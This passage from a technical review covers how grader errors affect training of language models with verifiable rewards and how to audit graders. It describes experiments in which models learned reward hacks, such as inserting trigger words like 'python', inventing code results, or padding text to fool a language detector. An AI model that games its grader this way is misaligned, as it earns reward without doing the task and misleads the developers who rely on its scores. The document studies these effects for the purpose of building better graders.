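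The FPR matters most for absolute scores on hard tasks. With an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 5%, an agent that solves 1% of tasks correctly scores 2.9%, nearly three times its true accuracy. A developer who knows both rates can recover the accuracy as (score − FPR)/J, and the next section explains how to estimate them. But the rates depend on what the agent produces. In the opening example, the agent with 10 lazy patches had an FPR of 25% and the better agent had an FPR of about 3%, which is why the worse agent scored higher.

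### Group-relative training

Most experiments on grader error use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each output against an answer key or a set of tests. The usual training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model produces a group of outputs for each prompt, often between 4 and 16, and the grader gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO calculates each output's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. An update makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

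If two of eight outputs pass, each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random grader error does to this method. A correct output earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so the gap between them is J. Subtracting the group average leaves that gap unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation σ turns it into J/σ. If p is the probability that the model answers a prompt wrongly, then on average p changes at the rate

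−η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Every factor apart from J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is above zero, wrong outputs become rarer and accuracy approaches 100%.
- If J is zero, accuracy has no systematic tendency to rise or fall.
- If J is below zero, wrong outputs take over.

When J (one minus the false positive and false negative rates) is above zero, noise affects only the speed of learning. A grader with error rates of 20% each (J = 0.6) produces learning at 60% of the noise-free speed when half of the outputs are wrong, but at 31% when only 5% are wrong. With a perfect grader, nearly all rewards in an almost solved group are equal, so their standard deviation σ is small, and dividing by σ magnifies the penalty for the few mistakes. Random false negatives keep σ large, which reduces this magnification. In the long run, the share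 of wrong outputs shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives, where t is training time, but only 1/t if there are any.

The derivation assumes that errors depend only on whether an output is correct, and that training can continue indefinitely. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python coding for two passes through the data. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But noise also lowered the final result, because two passes were too few to catch up. Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of grader error in *Checking the Checkers*. They report that the final scores in this experiment were 20.8 without noise and 14.6 to 16.0 at J = 0.3. They add that more training may not close such a gap if the method includes a KL penalty, because the policy then settles at an equilibrium that depends on J.

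### One grader in both uses

A hypothetical grader rejects 5% of correct outputs at random and accepts 2% of wrong ones, namely those that use a particular trick. An agent produces correct outputs 60% of the time, uses the trick 0.8% of the time (2% of the 40% that are wrong) and produces other wrong outputs 39.2% of the time. Its score is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.008, or 57.8%.

This is a good grader for an evaluation. The score is 2.2 points too low, which is less than half the standard error of a 100-item test. The trick contributes 0.8 points, which would be hard to notice even with 2,500 items. A true difference of 5 points between two agents with these error rates would be measured as 4.65 points.

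Training would maximise the KL-penalised objective from the previous section, average score − β × KL. The policy that maximises it gives each output its original probability multiplied by exp(b × expected reward), where b = 1/β, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A larger b means a weaker penalty and more optimisation pressure. The expected reward is 0.95 for a correct output, 1 for the trick and 0 for any other output.

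| b | Truly correct | Trick | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 0.8% | 57.8% |
| 5 | 97.8% | 1.7% | 94.6% |
| 20 | 96.5% | 3.5% | 95.2% |
| 50 | 86.0% | 14.0% | 95.7% |
| 86 | 50.4% | 49.6% | 97.5% |
| 200 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Moderate pressure is very useful because it removes the outputs that the grader rejects. After that, the only remaining gain is the 5% of rewards that correct outputs lose by chance. Correct outputs start out 75 times as common as the trick, but this ratio shrinks by a factor of exp(0.05b) while the score keeps rising, so the two are equally common at b = log(75)/0.05, or about 86.

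J started at 0.93, so by Rad and colleagues' rule accuracy should approach 100%. But the FPR is the share of the policy's current wrong outputs that are accepted. As training removes the rejected ones, the trick makes up more of the remainder. At b = 6.8, the FPR reaches 95%, J reaches zero, and true accuracy peaks at 98.1%. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates can drift during training, in which case their equation gives only the direction at each moment.

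The result changes if the grader always rejects the same 5% of correct outputs, for instance those in a format it can't read. The initial error rates and score are the same as before, but the other correct outputs now receive a reward of 1 every time, as the trick does, so the ratio of these outputs to trick outputs stays at 57 to 0.8. True accuracy rises to 98.6% and stays there however large b becomes. The decline in the table therefore requires both a trick that always works and random false negatives that slightly lower the expected reward for each correct output. If the false negatives come from a flaky test, running it twice and accepting either pass would cut them to 0.25% and move the break-even point from b = 86 to about 1,700.

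Even the fixed version is less safe on hard tasks. If 1% of the agent's outputs are correct at the start and 0.8% are tricks, strong optimisation leaves only 54% of its outputs correct. The formula also treats each output as separate, whereas a neural network can learn a trick on one task and apply it to all the others.

### Experiments with random error

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on maths problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of questions, so that all correct outputs for those questions received 0 and all wrong ones received 1. With 40% of questions reversed (J = 0.2), accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. With 50% reversed (J = 0), the model failed to learn. They used proximal policy optimization, an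 older method than GRPO, so the tolerance is not specific to GRPO.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python exercises and tested it on 90 others. They reversed the rewards for whole groups of outputs, drawing new reversals each time an exercise came up. Late in training, the noise-free runs averaged 89.0% of tests passed. Noise rates of 5% to 20% lowered that average by less than 1 point, and a rate of 30% lowered it by about 2. The 95% interval for the change at 20% runs from a drop of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment doesn't rule out a drop of more than 1 point. At 40%, the best score in each run averaged 81.7%, compared with 90.0% without noise.

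Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability f, the average update is J = 1 − 2f times the clean one. Reversing individual outputs gives the same J but scrambles the ranking within the group. Lv and colleagues avoided reversing individual outputs because they expected it only to slow training. Plesner and colleagues found it more harmful. Reversing 10% of individual outputs lowered the best score to 86.4%, whereas reversing 10% of groups left it at 89.1%. The 86.4% figure comes from only two runs, but the comparison suggests that J alone doesn't determine how much random error harms training.

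The amount of error that training tolerates also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that in Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions were reversed, although J was still 0.4. They also cite El Mansouri and colleagues, who found that independent random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, but omitted GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring that limit in a short test recovered about 6 points, so part of the loss came from the training set-up.

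### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and exploitable errors in the same task. The models added and subtracted decimal numbers, so a program could always compute the true answer. The researchers built specific mistakes into the grader used for training. In the exploitable versions, the grader accepted any output that contained a certain word, or any answer close enough to the right one. Each run lasted 500 steps with 256 outputs per step. The table shows true accuracy on new problems after training.

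| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random errors, 20% or 50% | 82.2–85.3% | 80.0–89.7% |
| Rejects one common answer format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two trigger words had very different effects because the models behaved differently when they used each one. They put "Certainly" at the start of an answer and mostly went on to solve the problem. Once nearly every output earned a reward, the models had little left to learn from, so accuracy stopped rising. When they used "python", they wrote something that looked like code and then invented its result. Training reinforced this whole pattern, even though the grader's initial false positive rate was very low.

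Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, which is the average advantage that outputs containing it would have under a perfect grader. They trained models with 51 three-word phrases as triggers. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of initial outputs and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model ended up repeating its instructions, and its accuracy fell to about 2%. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage (−0.14) but appeared in only 5.9% of initial outputs. The model stopped using it, and accuracy reached 89%. "To the result" appeared in 12.1% and had a conditional advantage of 0.27, so the model kept solving problems, but its accuracy stopped improving at 68%.

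A trigger that the model never produces does no harm. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training and learned almost as if the grader were perfect. The harm also depends on how reliably the grader rewards the trigger. When the grader falsely rewarded "python" only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the models did not exploit it. This fits the worked example, where the trick displaced correct work only because it was rewarded more reliably. But when the grader always rewarded "python", the word received only the same reward as a correct answer, so by the formula it should not have displaced correct answers. It probably did so because the same word worked on every problem, while each correct answer needs its own calculation.

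The grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well training worked. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer produced fewer false positives at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it led to lower accuracy. Egashira and colleagues also tried a grader that rejected every answer in English, so its false negative rate was close to 100% at the start. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to add repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers, and both then improved at arithmetic.

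The results held across three random seeds and, in their general pattern, for a 32-billion-parameter model. The triggers were artificial, but language-model judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a run by Zhao and colleagues in which 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted them. Five of 10 runs by Li and colleagues collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty outputs. Plesner and colleagues made one training run with each of two judges that predicted whether code would pass its tests. The run with a 30-billion-parameter judge peaked at 87.1%, while the run with a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 70.4% and then declined as the judge's scores rose. The researchers did not establish which errors caused the decline.

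### Wrong answer keys and leaky tests

Many practical errors are systematic but not easy to exploit. If an answer key contains a wrong answer, or a test suite accepts one particular faulty program, the grader makes the same mistake every time, but only on that task.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examines the effect of training on wrong answers. Earlier work had built a "100% wrong" set of maths problems by using a model's own mistakes as the answers. Zhu and Kang rechecked the set and removed 16.4% of the problems, mostly because the supposedly wrong answers were correct but differed from the official answer or its format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the remaining 12,769 problems scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answers. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers grew,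 by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 at 100%, and several improved versions of GRPO did no better.

An answer key is particularly harmful when its answer is a mistake the model already tends to make, because the model's wrong outputs will often match it and earn a reward. On such a problem the grader always rejects the correct answer, so J is below zero, and the equation predicts that the model will unlearn the correct answer. Yet the trained model did not collapse on new problems, scoring about as well as a model rewarded just for putting its answer in the required box. The wrong answers it learned were specific to each problem, but the habit of answering in the right format carried over to new ones. When the answer key contained random numbers, almost no outputs earned a reward, and accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below the untrained model's.

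Naturally occurring mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the opposite error, where tests accept wrong code. In this preregistered comparison, introduced in the opening section, a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model trained on 250 Python exercises, with five runs of 400 steps for each of two versions. The reward came from the original tests in one version, about three per exercise, and from about a hundred extra tests in the other. The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but on held-out exercises the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75.

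The share of false positives did not grow during training. Zhang examined all 2,821 that earned a reward and judged about 48% to be wrong code. The others were mostly disagreements between the two sets of tests. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs, so rewarding them taught the model no trick it could use on other problems. Two other small models gave similar results. In repository repair, one shortcut can work on many tasks, which may be why stricter tests did help in *Arctic-SWE*. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

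### "Good enough" or "destructive"?

The titles of Plesner and colleagues' paper and Zhu and Kang's paper seem to contradict each other. Gupta and Joshi resolve this by noting that random reversals cancel out over many updates, whereas a wrong answer key pushes the model in the same direction every time. Zhu and Kang criticise Lv and colleagues on the same grounds, since a program that checks answers makes the same mistake every time it checks the same output. Plesner and colleagues state that they did not test persistent biases.

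The type of error explains less of the disagreement than this suggests, because both types lowered MATH-500 scores by similar amounts. Scores fell by 3.8 points when the reward was reversed on 40% of questions, and by a little over 3 when 50% of the answers were wrong. The comparison is rough because the models and training methods differed. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different amounts of noise. Zhu and Kang's largest drops came from answer keys that were entirely wrong, which neither Lv and colleagues nor Plesner and colleagues tested.

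How much a loss of 3 or 4 points matters depends on how well training works without a correctness signal. Lv and colleagues trained one model with rewards for phrases such as "First I need to", regardless of its answers. It peaked at 70.2%, before its outputs became too long to finish. Accurate rewards raised that peak by 5.6 points, and reversing the rewards on 40% of questions removed 3.8 of those points. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, training with correct answers scored about 9 points higher than rewarding format alone, and making half of the answers wrong removed about a third of that gain. These are rough calculations from a few runs, but they show that a model can improve a great deal while missing much of the gain from accurate rewards.

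Exploitable errors are a different matter, because the loss can exceed everything that training would have gained. Neither title covers them.

### Gains from random rewards

The baseline matters even more given a result in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. J is zero for a random reward, so the equation predicts no systematic change. Models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, often did not show these gains.

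Shao and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain from random rewards to GRPO's limit on how much one update can change the probability of each word or symbol. They show that this limit favours behaviour that was already common. Before training, the Qwen model wrote code-like reasoning, without running any code, in 65% of its outputs, and random rewards raised this to over 90%. Answers written this way were more often correct, so accuracy rose too.

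Others suspect that the model had seen the benchmark. Gupta and Joshi cite a test by Wu and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and correctly reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper found that the update limit had too small an effect to explain the gains, and that models outside the Qwen family also improved. It argues that stronger models benefit more because fewer of their outputs are wrong, so fewer wrong outputs receive a reward by chance.

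Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that none of these explanations is complete. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, which rules out memorised answers. They trained two versions of an OLMo model on identical outputs with identical random rewards. One version came from the end of general pre-training and the other from slightly later, when the developers had begun to add more task-focused data. On outputs from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On outputs from the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. Since the rewarded outputs were the same, the difference must come from the model being trained.

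The prompt also mattered. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run ever exceeded 23%. They conclude that random updates can bring out an ability the model already has but seldom uses.

The most striking figures are for the best run, so they need careful interpretation. In one group of 16 runs that started at 13.5%, the best run reached 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. A developer can find the best run only by scoring all of them against correct answers, which adds information that the reward lacked.

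The cause is still unsettled, but an improvement after training doesn't show that the grader was accurate. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing the improvement with those from runs that use random rewards and runs that use format-only rewards, on more than one family of models and on a benchmark newer than the model.

### Precision or J

Developers often have to choose between a strict grader, which rejects more correct outputs, and a lenient one, which accepts more wrong ones. *Precision*, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, favours the strict grader. Gupta and Joshi note that the literature includes advice to put precision first and advice to maximise J. They attribute the advice on precision to Plesner and colleagues, who say in the current version of their paper that their experiment can't settle the matter. Plesner and colleagues varied the two error rates separately but applied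 each error to a whole group of outputs at once, so swapping the rates left the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from small effects of a penalty for bad formatting.

Precision depends on the agent as well as the grader. With the same error rates, the grader in the worked example has a precision of 98.6% for an agent that is correct 60% of the time and 32% for one that is correct 1% of the time. J is the same in both cases, so it is better for comparing graders on different agents, provided the graders' error rates stay the same.

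For random error, Rad and colleagues' result implies that learning speed depends on J/σ, where J is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a strict grader accepts 1% of incorrect outputs and rejects 50% of correct ones (J = 0.49), while a lenient grader accepts 20% of incorrect outputs and rejects 5% of correct ones (J = 0.75). When 10% of outputs are correct, J/σ is 2.1 for the strict grader and 1.7 for the lenient one, because the lenient grader's frequent false positives make its rewards more variable. When 90% are correct, J/σ is 1.0 for the strict grader and 2.3 for the lenient one. The strict grader is therefore better for training on hard tasks, and the lenient one on easy tasks.

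This calculation assumes large groups. With eight outputs per group and 10% of them correct, the strict grader would reject all eight about 61% of the time, leaving nothing to learn from. Training would be faster with the lenient grader here too. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiment, where most outputs were wrong, false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 14.6 when false positives dominated and 16.0 when false negatives did.

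Exploitable errors are a stronger reason to prefer a strict grader. A model can often learn to avoid false negatives, as it did when it switched to Chinese, but it learns to exploit false positives. Precision and J don't measure this risk because they describe only the outputs the model produces now. The worked example's grader had a J of 0.93 and a precision of 98.6%, but those figures don't show how exploitable it was. Before training with a grader, a developer also needs to know whether any wrong behaviour would be rewarded as much as correct work, and how easily the model could find it.

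### Models and tasks in the evidence

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. Few of the trained models have more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Several central results come from a single run or a single pair of model and judge. Qwen2.5-Math also appears to be familiar with MATH-500, which casts doubt on results that use both, including those of Shao and colleagues and some of Zhu and Kang's.

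Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of graders for agents that work over many steps. *Arctic-SWE* is one such study, but it compares only two sets of tests. An agent that can edit files and run commands has more ways to influence its grader than a model that writes one answer, so the small losses measured on maths problems and short exercises may not carry over to such agents.

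## Measuring a grader's errors on labelled samples

A developer can estimate a grader's false positive and false negative rates by comparing its verdicts on a sample of outputs with more trustworthy labels of the same outputs. A few hundred labels usually show whether a grader is accurate enough for reporting a score, but they can't show that it is safe to use as a reward, because training can find and reinforce errors that such a sample would probably miss.

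### Steps of the audit

1. Write down the true objective separately from the grader. For the import task, that means a rule such as "true only if the module name starts with a dot", not "passes the 60 tests".
2. Sample outputs from the policy that the optimisation will start from, with the same tasks, prompts and tools.
3. Label each output by a more trusted method, such as expert review or a much larger test suite, without showing the labeller the grader's verdict.
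4. Estimate both error rates, with intervals.
5. Break the rates down by task, by difficulty and by the form of the output.

Labellers need the written objective because a labeller who works from the grader's own criteria will repeat its omissions. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied graders for rules that decide whether an agent may use a tool. When they deleted one important rule from a grader's copy of the rules, the decisions changed in 10.1% of 124,416 possible situations. A labeller using the same copy would have found no errors.

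The labels also have to come from outside the training run. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer can observe during training is generally not enough to detect the wrong outputs that a grader accepts.

A simple random sample may contain very few outputs of one kind. If the grader accepts 2% of an agent's outputs on hard tasks, 200 random outputs will include about four accepted ones. The developer can instead sample accepted and rejected outputs separately and weight the results. Let A be the share of all outputs that the grader accepts, w the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, and c the share of rejected outputs that are correct. Then

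false positive rate = A × w / [A × w + (1 − A) × (1 − c)]

false negative rate = (1 − A) × c / [(1 − A) × c + A × (1 − w)].

Suppose the grader accepts 60% of outputs, and the labeller finds 3 wrong ones among 200 accepted and 15 correct ones among 200 rejected. Weighting the accepted sample by 60% and the rejected sample by 40% gives a false positive rate of 2.4% and a false negative rate of 4.8%. Without the weighting, a reader could easily mistake the 15 in 200, or 7.5%, for the false negative rate.

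Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *TinyV* that 38.5% of 226,000 responses that a widely used maths checker had rejected were correct. Their abstract describes this as a share of model-generated responses, but the figure excludes every response that the checker accepted. If the checker also accepted 700,000 correct responses, for example, its false negative rate would be 11%.

### How many labels are enough

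Suppose the sample contains 200 correct and 200 wrong outputs, and the grader rejects 10 of the correct ones (5%) and accepts 4 of the wrong ones (2%). The standard error of a rate p measured on n independent outputs is √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% margin is about twice that, which is 3.0 points for the false negative rate and 1.9 for the false positive rate. The *Wilson interval* is more reliable for rates near zero because it is not symmetric and never goes below zero. It runs from 2.7% to 9.0% for the false negative rate and from 0.8% to 5.0% for the false positive rate. J is 0.93 here, with a margin of about 0.04.

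A false positive count of zero also needs an interval. If the true false positive rate were 1%, the chance of finding no false positives in 300 wrong outputs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so finding none is still consistent with a rate of nearly 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n wrong outputs with no false positives is 3/n. The chance that a behaviour of frequency p appears at least once in a sample of n outputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as for best-of-n.

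| Outputs in sample | Upper limit if none shows the error | Chance of including a 1-in-10,000 behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

For an evaluation, 300 labelled outputs with no false positives may be enough, since a false positive rate below 1% adds less than a point to the score. But in training, rarer errors matter too. Each arithmetic run by Egashira and colleagues graded 128,000 outputs, so a trick that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would appear about 13 times even if training never made it more common. A labeller would have to check about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing the trick beforehand, and would still have to recognise it. At two minutes per output, that would take 1,000 hours. A developer who intends to use the metric as a reward therefore also needs to search deliberately for exploits, which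 the next section covers.

These formulas assume independent errors, but a weak test suite makes the same mistake on every attempt at its task. Zhang estimates that 47.6% of the false positives in the Python-exercise experiment were truly wrong code. If all 2,821 records were independent, the margin of error would be 1.8 points. Resampling whole tasks instead gives an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%, about as wide as 66 independent records would give. To estimate an overall rate, a developer should therefore spread the labelling over many tasks, with only a few outputs from each.

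Identifying which tasks have weak tests requires several outputs per task. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per exercise from the model before training and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Ranking the exercises by this count gave much the same order as ranking them by false positives in the later training run (a rank correlation of 0.80). In exercises where this audit had found a leak, 45.9% of rewarded solutions were false positives, compared with 2.1% in the others. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of these false positives.

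But 16 solutions give little information about the grader's errors on a hard exercise, because few of them pass the original tests. On one exercise, only four did. All four also passed the extra tests, but the true share of false positives could still be as high as 60%.

### What audits of checkers and judges find

Answer checkers, which use fixed rules to compare a final answer with a reference, mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label 8,000 responses to maths questions. Human judgements nearly always agreed with the 1,000 labels that were checked. For each of three common checkers, more than 99% of the answers it accepted were correct. But on average the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers, and the figure reached 22% on a harder dataset.

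Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four checker configurations without any labelling. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, so any rejection was an error. Xin also counted crashes separately from rejections, because a checker that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise appear to have a false positive rate of zero.

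| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Verdict returned | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison after clean-up | 95.2% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (50%) |
| Text, then numeric, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX mode | 79.9% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression mode | 53.8% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (74%) |

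The last two rows show the same library under different settings, which gave different results on 49.9% of pairs. The checker in the second row never rejected an equivalent answer, so all its failures were crashes. Each percentage covers only the forms of answer that the checker is supposed to handle, so the four test sets differ somewhat. The percentages also don't measure how often a checker would reject a real model's answers, because models don't write these variants equally often.

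Xin's breakdown also revealed false positives that an overall rate would hide. The checker with a numeric stage accepted 16% of answers that were off by one. The accepted answers all had reference answers of 10,000 or more, because the checker allows a relative error of 0.01% and so treats 10,001 as equal to 10,000.

Language-model judges more often err by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Cai and colleagues on the MATH-500 benchmark. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. One maths reward model was an exception, accepting only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. Test suites usually err by accepting wrong solutions, but in one audit 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote were defective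 and rejected the official fix. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the error depends on what the grader checks and who built it.

A grader's error rate can also depend on how hard the problem is. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers without a reference. Gupta and Joshi report that the judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. In 39.1% of the wrong rejections on hard problems, the judge had made a mistake in its own solution. An audit that reports only an average would miss the difference between hard and easy problems, which matters because a model has the most to learn from hard ones.

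Audits of agents tend to be small because each attempt is long and expensive to label. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of instructions for a judge of customer-service agents. The judge passed 17.3% of failed attempts with one set and 11.5% with the other. Quinn and colleagues describe this as about half as many, but it is a third fewer. The percentages imply 52 failed attempts, so the difference is only three attempts, nine against six, and the Wilson intervals are about 9% to 30% and 5% to 23%. Quinn and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's overall agreement with the true outcomes did not differ significantly between the two sets.

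### When the labels are wrong

A reward can be wrong because the answer key is wrong, or because the program that compares outputs with the key makes a mistake. Zhu and Kang argue that developers can often fix the program, whereas wrong keys are a more persistent problem in large datasets. Huang and colleagues' audit checked only whether outputs matched the key, so it couldn't detect wrong keys. Gupta and Joshi cite estimates that errors affect 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a popular set of programming exercises, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset that marks the individual steps of maths solutions.

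The audit's labels also contain errors, and a few can make a low false positive rate look high. Suppose an agent gets 900 of 1,000 outputs right, and the grader makes no mistakes. If the labeller wrongly marks 2% of the correct outputs as wrong, 118 outputs carry the label "wrong", and the grader accepts 18 of them. Its apparent false positive rate is about 15%, although the true rate is zero. Rechecking every case where the grader and the label disagree can correct these errors. A random sample of the cases where they agree also needs rechecking, since both may have made the same mistake.

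Zhang's audit shows how much rechecking can change the results. In an initial check of 24 apparent false positives, 8 verdicts depended on peculiarities of the tests. In a second check, further evidence overturned the verdicts on 6 of 20 programs that Zhang had classed as wrong. Zhang then reviewed every apparent false positive under written rules. As the rules improved, the share that were truly wrong code fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6%. Some of the extra tests rejected correct code, and others used inputs that the exercise didn't allow.

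Two models that agree are less reliable than two independent labellers, because models can share mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading model judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. Xu and colleagues counted a rejected response as correct only if two language models both labelled it correct. They checked by hand 200 of the responses counted as correct and found one error. That confirms the positive labels but doesn't show how many correct responses the two models missed.

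### Why pairwise accuracy predicts training poorly

The usual test of a learned reward model is *pairwise accuracy*, or how often the model ranks the better of two outputs higher. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether this accuracy predicts how well a policy performs after optimisation against the model. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels, then treated each in turn as the true objective and the other nine as proxies. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the optimised policy's performance on the true objective was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Proxies of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results.

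Newer benchmarks are better tests, but their scores still don't reliably predict how well a reward model will work in training. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) test whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four, mostly using previously unpublished prompts from real users. They report that scores correlate strongly with best-of-n results. For PPO, however, the best reward model also depends on the policy. Performance can drop sharply if the two don't descend from the same base model, so a developer can't choose a reward model by score alone. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models' scores match individual users' preferences, predicts downstream performance better than earlier benchmarks, but its rank correlation with PPO results is only 0.37.

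*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two judge models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. Each judge then supplied the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose in both runs, but the model improved with Qwen3-14B as judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the judges' explanations. In one example, a judge compares replies to someone whose presentation went badly. It correctly chooses a sympathetic reply, but gives the reply's bullet points as the reason. A policy that learns from such a judge can add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. Across the benchmarks, 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct choices had an explanation that didn't match the reference, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. This fits the training results, but the comparison covers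 only two judges, and a model's stated reason may not be what determined its choice. Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference explanations and also judged the matches, so its errors could affect both.

The earlier example of a 1-in-1,000 exploit shows why high accuracy offers little protection. Suppose the grader gives the exploit a score of 5, though its true value is average, and scores honest outputs exactly. A random pair includes an exploit about 0.2% of the time, and the grader ranks about half of those pairs wrongly, so its pairwise accuracy is 99.9%. But best-of-n with 1,000 draws returns the exploit 63% of the time. High accuracy can coexist with this failure because accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, even though optimisation depends mostly on the outputs with the highest scores.

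The choice of test pairs also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that an estimate can mislead if the benchmark's prompts or outputs differ substantially from those in training. Wen and colleagues' results support this only in part. Under PPO, the correlation weakened as they replaced more of the test prompts with different ones. But sampling the test responses from the model to be optimised did not consistently help, and the quality of the responses mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs combined a top response with a middling one, presumably because PPO pushes the policy towards top responses.

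A checker that scores better on labelled samples can still produce worse training results. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to recognise correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning raised the model's average precision from 68% to 73% and the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%. But when the model was used as part of the reward, the policy trained with the fine-tuned version reached a lower peak accuracy than the one trained with the original (55.6% against 57.3%), because it learned to give wrong answers that the fine-tuned version accepted.

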